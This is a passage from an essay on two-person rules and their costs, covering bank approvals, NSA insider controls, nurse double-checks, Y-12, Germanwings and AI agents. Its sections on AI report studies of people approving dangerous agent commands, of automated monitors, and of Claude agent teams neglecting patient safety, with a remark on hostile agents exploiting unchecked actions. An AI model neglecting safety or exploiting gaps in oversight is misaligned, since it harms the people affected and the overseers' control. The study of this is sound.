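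## Whether the second person really checks

Two bank officers can approve a fraudulent payment without looking at it, and the records will still show that the bank followed its two-person rule. To stop a wrong payment, the second officer has to examine it carefully, have information that did not come from the first officer, know enough to recognise the problem, and be free to refuse.

A weakness at any of these stages lets wrong payments through, and the weaknesses compound. Suppose the second officer looks properly at 80% of wrong payments, has the right information for 80% of those, recognises 80% of those as wrong, and dares to refuse 80% of the ones recognised. The chance of stopping a wrong payment is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. An officer who is fairly good at every stage would therefore let most wrong payments through, even without collusion or coercion.

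### A rule only partly in force

Organisations sometimes announce a rule and never fully adopt it. After Edward Snowden took documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the agency drew up 40 measures to protect its systems from insiders. One required two-person control of access to data centres and machine rooms. In June 2015, the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

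The Pentagon's inspector general then audited seven of the measures, chosen because they addressed the greatest risks. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) found that the NSA had effectively carried out two of the seven and partly carried out two more, one of them the two-person rule. The auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. It had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, which is more access than ordinary work requires.

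When a rack is unlocked, oversight depends more on the second person noticing if a colleague touches the wrong machine. A rule about rooms also doesn't cover an administrator who logs in from a desk elsewhere. The NSA used a second stage of authentication for that, but the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that it did not cover all high-risk users. According to a news story reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, the NSA's own inspector general was still finding plans for multi-person access in 2018 that the agency had not carried out.

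The Pentagon's auditors read logs, interviewed staff and tried the racks. These are good ways to check whether a rule is in force, but someone has to watch partners at work to learn whether they would notice a wrong act.

### Double-checking medicines

Researchers have studied double-checking in hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked the dose then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patient's medical records.

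The study distinguishes independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out separately what the patient should receive. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by holding out a syringe and asking, "Five milligrams, all right?" Hospital policy required two nurses for 3,563 of the doses.

| How the nurses checked | Doses | Share |
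|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

An auditor counting signatures would have reported that nurses followed the policy more than 93% of the time. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the difference was not significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit from primed checks. It included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about them.

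Nurses could decide whether to have the other 1,577 doses checked, and they asked a colleague to check 416 of them. Those 416 doses had 29% lower odds of an error. A nurse who chooses to ask for a check may want the colleague's answer rather than just the signature that a mandatory check requires. But nurses who ask for extra checks may also be more careful in general, and an observational study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

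Earlier evidence is thin. Koyama and colleagues reviewed research published up to October 2018, found 13 relevant studies and rated three of them good. None measured harm to patients. Only two of the three good studies tested whether double-checking reduced errors, and their results differed. In one, observers watched 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, and double-checked doses had 56% lower odds of an error. The other, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, found no clear effect on the wrong doses that the researchers had planted.

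| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

If one nurse has a 9% chance of catching a wrong dose, two nurses working independently should have about a 17% chance. The double-checking pairs did better than that, but the numbers were small, and the comparison was not quite fair because the double-check used insulin and the single check used a sedative. Nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy. Even so, two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the wrong dose.

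The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without, a reduction of 29%. However, the researchers relied on charts and incident reports to find errors. Koyama and colleagues put the usual rate at 20% to 25% of doses, nearly a hundred times higher, so the trial probably missed most errors.

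In a British children's hospital that the review covers, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. A second person's arithmetic would probably help most at that step. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted drug errors, found that participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in a proper double-check.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double-check could have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and still passed it, so completing more of the checks would not have helped.

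Rank also affects whether the second person speaks up. Koyama and colleagues describe junior nurses who did not correct a senior colleague's error, and researchers saw this directly in the simulation with the 43 pairs. A junior nurse may have the attention, knowledge and information to find a mistake and still not feel able to point it out.

One children's intensive care unit stopped requiring most of its double-checks, keeping them for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, found no difference in error rates or patient harm before and after the change. The unit's policy had called for independent checks, but Westbrook and colleagues' results suggest that nurses may not have performed them independently.

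Researchers have begun to test independent checking directly. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026) compared the two methods in a randomised trial of 41 simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In Britain, the public health research funder NIHR (2025) describes a five-year programme that includes a planned trial, on real wards, of a safe way for one nurse to check alone.

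All of this research concerns honest mistakes. Priming is a greater danger under a two-person rule meant to stop betrayal, because a dishonest colleague has a reason to mislead the person checking.

### Too many alarms and too many requests

On 28 July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium and beat on its wall with a hammer. The site's sensors raised the alarm, but people failed to follow it up. Although the protesters were outsiders, the site's defence had the same weakness as a careless double-check.

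The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) reports that one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera and missed the protesters who had broken in, although they appeared in the picture. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive noticed the protesters only when they came up to the patrol vehicle to surrender.

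Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the guards had apparently grown tired of investigating them. A senior official told the inspector general that false alarms may have contributed to complacency, along with too much reliance on stopgaps for broken equipment. The usual stopgap for a broken camera was to send a guard to look. The site therefore depended most on its guards' attention when false alarms were making them less attentive.

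Ignoring alarms can feel reasonable to a guard. If a site has ten false alarms a day and one intrusion in ten years, a guard who assumes every alarm is false will be right 36,500 times and wrong once. The same base-rate problem makes the polygraph unreliable, and here it affects the people who are supposed to make forecasting unnecessary.

People who supervise AI agents also receive many requests for approval. Anthropic designed its programming agent, Claude Code, to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

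Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But the company also tested 1,053 paid professionals by replacing one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

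The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. The decline is within one session, so it does not show whether users become less careful over months. Other figures suggest many users want fewer interruptions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

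Anthropic's answer is auto mode, separate software that reviews each action in the user's place. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison itself, but the gap is too large for modest flaws in the study to explain.

In the published counts, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped six of those. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the testers should have stopped about 16. Using both would have reduced the misses only to 110, so a tired human reviewer adds very little to a good automated one. The result does not show how well either would do against an agent trying to get a harmful command approved. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

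Users are much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste more than danger, but they show that people read what they are approving when the requests are few and the choice matters to them.

### When checking is someone else's job

AI agents don't get bored the way a guard does, but they can still leave checking to one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, with one project manager and eight programmers. The job was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much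 safety to give up.

The researchers tried this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a good result on one task will carry over to another.

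Diffusion of responsibility is social psychologists' term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Scott Sagan warned of the same thing in guards who leave the work to their colleagues. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. They noticed harmful results less often, and when they did, they were less likely to try to fix them. Each programmer had a module to write and tended to stay within it.

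The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the gain in the share of sepsis cases the software caught, in percentage points over an ordinary team's software, after adjusting for the model. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears once the analysis accounts for whether agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
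|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the safety of the whole system and authority to change any file. Having a safety lead helped some models more than others, and combining it with the document was the most reliable arrangement. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, which suggests that an organisation's policy of making security everyone's job may not work.

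The explanation is less certain than the gaps themselves. Another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had tested, found and fixed problems. The researchers had told it how each run turned out, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, these behaviours explained the gap less well. Srinivasan and colleagues also studied only Claude models, all working towards a shared goal. If one agent had a harmful aim, giving it authority over every file would make matters worse, so someone needs to check the safety lead's work too.

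### Culture and rules

The nurses had a double-checking policy, Y-12 had procedures for responding to alarms, and the NSA had a plan. Many security specialists conclude that culture matters more than rules. Bunn and Sagan quote General Eugene Habiger, a former commander of US strategic forces, as saying that good security is "20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". They describe guards in the United States and Russia who slept on duty, patrolled with unloaded guns or switched off detectors that gave too many false alarms. At one Russian facility, staff left a security door propped open on the day American auditors came to photograph it.

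Adding rules can make this worse. Bunn and Sagan cite a specialist who estimates that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. He gives no data for the figure, but employees who face enough pointless rules may well stop taking the useful ones seriously.

Relying on culture is difficult because culture is hard to verify. To claim that employees care about security is to predict what they will want to do, which is the kind of judgement that constraints were supposed to replace. Before the break-in, senior officials considered Y-12 one of the most innovative and best-performing sites of its kind, but their ratings drew on the contractors' assessments of themselves.

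An organisation can test a rule by attempting the forbidden act and seeing whether anyone stops it, but the people being tested have a stake in the result. In 2004, the Energy Department's inspector general found that Y-12's guards had been cheating in mock attacks for years. Managers told them up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, and several participants said defenders had disabled the sensors that recorded whether they had been shot. The security contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance. A few months after the 2012 break-in, Security Magazine's *Report Blames DOE for Compromised Security Test at Y-12* (2012) described a separate investigation into how guards there had obtained the questions for a written test in advance.

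An honest test can also measure the wrong thing. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that when Y-12's staff tested security equipment, they confirmed only that it was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. One feature had failed, and if it had been working, it would probably have exposed the protesters before they reached the building.

Habiger may be right that culture matters, since rules do little if the people following them don't care. But a manager who wants to rely on culture needs evidence of it, and the best evidence is what staff do when they don't know the rule is being tested.

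### Making a check real

A bank can test its second officers by planting errors. Someone outside the department occasionally sends through a false payment with a changed account number, and the system holds the money whatever the officers decide. If the officers catch all of 60 such payments, the bank can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. The planted errors need to include difficult cases, because a dishonest colleague would choose the error that is hardest to spot.

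Planted errors also give officers something to find. If an officer reviews 20 payments a day and one in 10,000 is wrong, the officer will see a wrong one about every two years, which makes it hard to stay alert. If the bank plants an error in one of every 200 payments, the officer will see one about every ten working days.

Keeping the number of checks small helps protect attention. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of an available colleague or a belief that the check was unnecessary. It recommends requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them. *Independent double checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, also supports selective use and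 warns that hospitals often add a double-check as a quick fix for a badly designed process.

Rotating partners should make it harder for two officers to come to trust each other's work, or to collude. The case for rotation rests more on reasoning than on measurement. But a partner who is new to the work may not recognise a wrong payment, so the bank should rotate only officers who know the job.

The second officer also has to be able to refuse without losing pay or a boss's good opinion. The bank can test this by having a senior manager present some of the planted errors, then comparing how often junior officers refuse them with how often they refuse the same errors from a peer.

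## What the constraints cost

The last premise in the case for constraints is that the protection they provide outweighs their drawbacks. Wages are the easiest drawback to estimate. A constraint can also stop someone from acting in an emergency, create a new danger, or offend the honest people it restricts.

### Labour and delay

Suppose a bank's officers make 50,000 payments a year that need a second approval, and each check takes five minutes. The checks take about 4,200 hours a year. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year and costs $100,000, the bank needs about 2.3 more employees, which costs about $230,000 a year.

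Suppose the bank uses AI agents that take five million actions a year, and it wants a person to approve every one. At five minutes each, the approvals would take about 230 employees and cost about $23 million a year. Each check still costs $4.63, but the agent's work is much cheaper than an officer's. If an action costs the bank five cents, checking it costs more than 90 times as much.

These figures assume that the reviewers are never idle, which would make the delays intolerable. If requests reach a single reviewer at random and the checks vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision:

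time to decision = length of a check ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

If each check takes five minutes, the average wait for an approval, including the check, is 10 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 50 minutes at 90% and 100 minutes at 95%. The wait is shorter when several reviewers share one queue, but the bank still has to pay for some idle time. An agent that needs 20 approvals in a row would wait more than three hours even at 10 minutes each.

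Physical work has the same problem. *No Dark Corners* (Catrantzos, 2010), a study of insider threats to services such as power and water, notes that employers seldom have enough staff to pair people up all the time. It suggests cameras for the most critical operations. A camera costs less than a second worker, but it only records what happens, and someone has to be watching to stop a wrong act.

The bank could instead have people check only the riskiest 2% of the agents' actions, which would take 100,000 checks, or 4.6 employees. A hostile agent would then look for harm it could do within the other 98%, so the bank would need to limit the total harm those actions could do. Checking fewer actions might also improve the checks, since people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them.

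### When a constraint pays for itself

A constraint pays if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

N × q × e × L > C

N is the number of acts in a year, q is the chance that an act is harmful, e is the share of harmful acts the constraint stops, L is the average loss from a harmful act, and C is the constraint's yearly cost.

The second-officer rule costs $230,000 a year for the 50,000 payments in the earlier example. If the second officer stops half of all wrongful payments and the average wrongful payment loses $100,000, the rule breaks even at 4.6 wrongful payments a year, or about one in 11,000 payments. With ten wrongful payments a year, the rule prevents $500,000 in losses, more than twice its cost. With only one, it prevents $50,000, which is $180,000 less than its cost.

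How well people check matters just as much. In an Anthropic test, only 13.6% of the people supervising its programming agent refused a dangerous command. If the bank's officers caught wrongful payments at the same rate, there would have to be about 17 such payments a year for the rule to break even.

To apply this test, the bank needs to estimate q, a base rate, and it can't do so reliably from a clean record. Suppose the average loss is $10 million, so that the rule breaks even at one wrongful payment every 22 years. A bank that has gone 20 years without one may still need the rule, because its record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every seven years. At that rate, the rule would save much more than it costs. Once the rule is in force, the bank can learn even less from its record, because a thief deterred by the rule leaves no trace.

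### Always and never

A lock that prevents wrongful acts can also prevent legitimate ones. The US military has faced an extreme version of this problem with its nuclear weapons. Milan, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, which credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma". Political leaders demanded that commanders always be able to destroy many kinds of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, even after a nuclear attack on the United States. They also demanded that commanders never have a serious weapons accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use.

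Sagan wrote that the military had been "asked to do the impossible". He thought the commands did worse than people knew at the time but better than anyone should have expected. He attributed the problems he found to the limits of organisations in general rather than to incompetence.

Adding safeguards against unauthorised launches also makes valid orders more likely to fail. Suppose a valid launch order has to pass five safeguards, such as codes and keys, and each has an independent 1% chance of blocking it by mistake. The order will fail about 4.9% of the time. Removing three safeguards would cut that to about 2%, but an unauthorised order would have only two to get past. Better engineering can make each safeguard more reliable, which reduces both risks, but with any given set of safeguards, commanders still have to decide which failure they fear more.

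Most organisations face a milder version of this problem. Suppose a hospital requires two nurses to open a drug cabinet, patients urgently need a drug from it 200 times a year, and the second nurse is unavailable 1% of the time. On average, two patients a year will have to wait for a drug they need immediately. The hospital can reduce these delays by letting any two nurses from a larger group open the cabinet (a k-of-n scheme), but patients will still wait if too many of those nurses are absent at once.

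The hospital could add an emergency override that lets one nurse open the cabinet alone but sounds an alarm and leaves a record. But a thief could also declare an emergency, so the hospital would be detecting and deterring theft rather than blocking it. It could no longer claim that a nurse acting alone cannot steal drugs, whatever the nurse wants. It could recover part of that claim by having the override release only a single dose, which limits the theft without delaying the patient.

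### Germanwings Flight 9525

An airliner's cockpit door has to meet the same two demands, letting the crew in and keeping hijackers out. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required doors that resist forced entry. They allowed for a pilot falling ill, but assumed that anyone who wanted to seize the aircraft would be outside the cockpit. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describes how that assumption failed on 24 March 2015.

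Germanwings Flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. At 10.30 local time, with the Airbus A320 cruising at 38,000 feet, the captain told the co-pilot that he was leaving the cockpit. About half a minute after the cockpit door opened, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting, and the aircraft began to descend.

Four minutes after the captain left the cockpit, he or another crew member pressed the buzzer to ask for entry. The co-pilot did not open the door. He ignored calls over the cabin interphone, calls from civil and military air traffic controllers, and knocking. In the last two minutes the cockpit recorder picked up violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps at 10.41, killing everyone on board.

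The co-pilot had apparently rehearsed on the outbound flight that morning. The captain left him alone for four and a half minutes while the aircraft was descending under instructions from controllers. The flight recorder shows that the co-pilot repeatedly selected an altitude of 100 feet during that time. The changes did not affect the descent because of the mode the autopilot was in, and he selected a normal altitude again before the captain came back.

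The warning signs in his medical history were much stronger than lateness or a bad mood. He had suffered severe depression with suicidal thoughts in 2008 and 2009. After he recovered, aviation doctors restored his medical certificate on the condition that it would become invalid if he relapsed. They examined him regularly until July 2014 and saw nothing that worried them.

In December 2014 the co-pilot began consulting doctors about his sleep and his eyesight. In February 2015 a physician diagnosed an anxiety disorder and referred him for psychiatric treatment, and a psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants. Two weeks before the crash, the physician suspected a psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital. On 12 March the physician signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. Germanwings never received that certificate or two others from February and March.

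The airline depended on the co-pilot to report his own illness, but he had strong reasons not to. According to the BEA, losing his licence would have cost him €60,000 and an income his insurance did not cover, and ended the career he wanted. The illness may also have impaired his judgement about whether he was fit to fly.

The pilot's doctors could have gone to prison for up to a year for breaching confidentiality. German law excused people who acted to avert an imminent danger, but it gave doctors no clear guidance on when that applied. The BEA thinks the doctors probably assumed he would stay at home. His colleagues also missed the illness, although he had flown on 35 days in the previous three months.

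Better screening might have prevented the crash, since an airline that had seen the referral to hospital would surely have grounded the pilot. But the BEA advised against more thorough psychiatric assessments for all pilots because it thought they would keep many healthy pilots grounded for long periods while waiting for clearance. It favoured closer assessment of pilots with a known history of mental illness, financial protection for those who lose their licence, and clearer rules for doctors. These measures make an existing sign more likely to reach someone who can act on it.

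### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, published *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), a one-page bulletin recommending that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When a pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. The recommendation was temporary and not binding, but many airlines adopted it. The United States already had such a rule.

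A flight attendant in the cockpit falls short of a true two-person rule, because someone without pilot training may not notice a wrong altitude setting or know how to correct it. The main thing the attendant can do is open the door. The BEA added that a second person might interrupt the narrow, fixed thinking that often precedes suicide. It judged that the rule would make a deliberate crash harder but not impossible, since some pilots had crashed their aircraft with another pilot beside them.

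ECA's *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), a position paper from the European pilots' association, objected that the measures taken after the crash did not rest on a thorough assessment of threats and risks. EASA, the regulator, was already running a survey, which drew 3,784 responses from 56 countries. Individual pilots supplied 86% of them, so EASA also analysed a smaller sample of 268 with a fuller mix of airlines, authorities, trade associations and cabin crew. Its *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016) reports that 165 of the 268 did not consider the measures effective and appropriate, while 81 did.

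Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned security. They also mentioned distraction, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and unclear instructions about what the attendant should do. Their answers are a useful list of problems but a weak measure of the rule's effect, because many respondents were the people whom the rule supervised or the companies that paid for it. EASA also warned that the answers might not represent the industry.

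In July 2016 the regulator let each airline decide whether a pilot could stay alone in the cockpit. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) reproduces the new advice, under which an airline was to consider its psychological screening, the stability of its pilots' employment, their access to support, and its own ability to manage psychological risks. All four bear on whether a pilot is likely to become dangerous, so relaxing the constraint once again made safety depend on predicting this.

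German airlines dropped the rule the following spring. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) gives their association's reasons. When a pilot changed places with an attendant, the door had to be opened more often and more obviously, which might help an attacker get in. The swap also took the attendant away from passengers who might need help. The association also counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 and only four pilot suicides. According to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017), the four did not include Germanwings, and in two of them the pilot had been alone in the cockpit.

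The airlines needed to compare the deaths the rule would prevent with the deaths the extra door openings would cause under current conditions. Those historical counts give neither number. With 268 hijackings for every earlier suicide, if the rule halved deliberate crashes, a 0.2% rise in hijackings would cancel the benefit, assuming the two kinds of event were equally deadly. They are not, because most hijackings end without killing everyone on board. Many of the 1,074 hijackings also took place decades before airlines had reinforced doors.

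A different kind of incident revived the rule. On 17 February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville went to the lavatory, and the co-pilot lost consciousness while alone in the cockpit. Stambaugh (2025), in *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*, reports that the autopilot kept the aircraft flying steadily with 205 people on board. Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, examined the case in *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024). Its main recommendation, according to Learmount in *Ladies and gentlemen, your pilot is unconscious*, was that a cabin crew member should join any pilot left alone. The co-pilot had no history of such episodes, and the investigators' medical advice was that even a specific test would not have found the condition unless he had a seizure during the examination.

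Screening for bad intentions would not have helped in that case, and medical screening would almost certainly have failed too. A second person in the cockpit could have told the captain immediately. The attendant is also better suited to this task than to preventing sabotage, since noticing that a pilot has collapsed takes little training.

In May 2026 EASA restored its recommendation that two authorised people be in the cockpit throughout a flight. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites the Lufthansa and Germanwings flights and two other incidents, from 2012 and 2013. It concludes that the rule has not introduced risks greater than that of a crew member being locked out of the cockpit, based on experience in countries such as the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that had kept the rule voluntarily. It publishes no figures for that comparison, so outsiders cannot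 check it. The advice is still not binding, and national authorities may exempt an airline that documents an equally safe alternative.

The new version also addresses many of the earlier complaints. Airlines should keep the door open as briefly as possible, train the attendant in cockpit communication and emergencies, and leave the senior attendant in the cabin. The attendant must sit somewhere other than a pilot's seat and has defined duties, including operating the door and reporting an emergency. Some of the problems that led airlines to abandon the rule came from how hastily they had introduced it.

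### Whether control makes people less cooperative

Constraints may also change how people behave when nobody is checking. The best-known evidence comes from an economics experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), which paired volunteers as a "principal" and an "agent". The agent started with 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

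A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if the principal imposed one, so a principal who expected selfishness should always impose a minimum. But many agents were generous until a principal tried to control them.

| Minimum available to the principal | Average gift when the principal imposed it | Average gift when the principal left the agent free |
|---|---|---|
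| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 17.4 |

The low minimum cut the average gift by about half, while the high one raised it. The low minimum offended the generous agents and got little from the selfish ones. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. When other economists repeated the versions with low and medium minimums on 364 new subjects, the hidden costs were mostly small and the results largely conflicted with the original ones. Yet when the same subjects answered questions about imaginary workplaces, they said that control would lower their motivation, much as people had in the original study. People may resent the idea of control more than they punish it. Another experiment again found that imposing a minimum could reduce what agents gave, so the effect is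 probably real but depends on the people and the setting.

The five-point minimum lowered the average gift, but it raised the least an agent could give from zero to five. An employer who wants effort does worse under the minimum, but for one who fears betrayal by the worst employee, preventing a disaster may be worth some lost goodwill.

Losing that goodwill can be expensive, however. If 10,000 employees who cost $100,000 each a year did 1% less work because they resented a rule, the employer would lose $10 million a year. Security may suffer too. Bunn and Sagan warn that disgruntled staff are less likely to report odd behaviour or point out weaknesses. Suppose five colleagues notice signs of a plot, and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If resentment lowers each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to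 41%.

The economist Bruno Frey made a broader argument in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), whose title refers to Hume's maxim. When laws are designed for the worst citizens, he argued, the others see that the state doesn't trust them, which weakens their own reasons for behaving well. The state then needs more control to make up for the lost virtue. As evidence he pointed to Switzerland, where people evaded less tax in cantons that gave citizens more direct say over policy. Cantons differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Frey's argument also applies better to taxes, where the state depends on millions of people being fairly honest, than to a vault, where a single thief can cause the whole loss.

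Grievances matter most in the rare employee who might act on them. Bunn and Sagan report that 92% of the saboteurs in Moore and colleagues' study attacked after a bad event at work, though this figure, too, comes only from offenders. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to visible action, praise for good work, and dealing with bullying bosses. These measures are cheap and don't require anyone to identify the future saboteur.

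### Trust, teams and impartial rules

In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary for the security think tank RUSI, the British personnel security specialist Paul Martin argues that the purpose of personnel security should be to build trust, not only to prevent harm. He writes that organisations with high trust are, on average, more innovative and resilient, decide faster and waste less on bureaucracy. He gives no figures, and successful organisations may find it easier to build trust.

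Martin would like employers to evaluate trustworthiness continuously, instead of trusting people blindly or checking them once every several years. But he admits that this remains mostly an aspiration, and that some lists of behavioural warning signs seem to rest on little more than guesswork. Most of his programme therefore depends on forecasts that he accepts nobody can yet make well. What he calls a welfare approach, in his ten principles for CREST, a British centre for security research, doesn't need these forecasts. Employers would help people with their problems early instead of hunting for a few "rotten apples", and would still need several layers of defence.

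Catrantzos would rely on co-workers. He asked twelve experienced investigators, security specialists and managers the same series of questions in three rounds. At first they favoured the usual remedies, including audits and monitoring. When he asked them to imagine carrying out an attack, they concluded that these remedies would have done little to stop them. Some also said that intrusive monitoring backfires because staff make a game of defeating it and then teach newcomers how, and a newcomer may be an infiltrator.

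He proposes that colleagues act as "co-pilots" who share responsibility for the work and can see what the others are doing. New employees would never be alone with a critical system, and they would leave at the end of their probation unless they had shown they were worth keeping. A camera would let someone send help if a worker got hurt, and would also discourage sabotage.

Much of this is a two-person rule with a friendlier explanation, which may well matter because people accept a companion who is there for their safety more readily than an inspector. But Catrantzos acknowledges that nobody has tested the model in a real organisation, and twelve experts' opinions cannot replace such a test. The Germanwings case is also discouraging for any plan that depends on colleagues noticing trouble. Airline crews work side by side, but they change partners so often that subtle changes in a person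 are easy to miss.

Defenders of constraints have a good reply to the complaint about distrust, because a rule that applies to everyone does not single anyone out. When officials suggested moving Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, she refused, because removing people from one community would have damaged her claim to be secular. Some of Nidal Hasan's fellow officers hesitated to report him partly because disciplining a Muslim for his political statements might have looked like discrimination. In both cases, according to Bunn and Sagan, acting on a suspicion would have meant singling someone out. A rule that no guard may be alone with the prime minister would have applied to guards of every faith, although it would not have stopped two guards conspiring together.

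Kosfeld and Falk's experiment gives this reply some support. In one version, the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 points themselves, and agents gave more than when the principal chose to impose it. The agents seem to have objected more to the principal's distrust than to the limit.

Universal rules can still cause offence. In 2023 Britain's security authority changed its definition of an "insider" to cover everyone with access, instead of only those who misuse it. Martin warned in a RUSI publication that the definition is perfectly logical, but that using it carelessly could give staff the message that nobody can be trusted. Universal rules also have to be applied impartially, because if managers exempt themselves, other staff will reasonably conclude that the rules are aimed at them.

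### If AI systems can be wronged

Constraints might also harm the AI system itself, if it has interests of its own. The philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, with Toni Sims, point out in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that many safety measures, including confinement, surveillance, deception and altering a subject's mind, would raise serious ethical questions if people used them on humans or other animals. They conclude that protecting people from AI systems is in moderately strong tension with protecting the systems themselves, and they recommend looking for measures that do both.

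Nobody knows whether current AI systems can be wronged, so the constraints may do them no harm. If they do, the harm will vary a great deal between constraints. Limiting how fast data can leave a building probably does a model little harm, while constantly deceiving it in staged tests, or erasing each copy when its task ends, might do much more. A company that runs millions of copies would also repeat any such harm millions of times. When two constraints protect people equally well, the company therefore has a reason to choose the one that would do the model less harm.

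## Predicting what the actor is able to do

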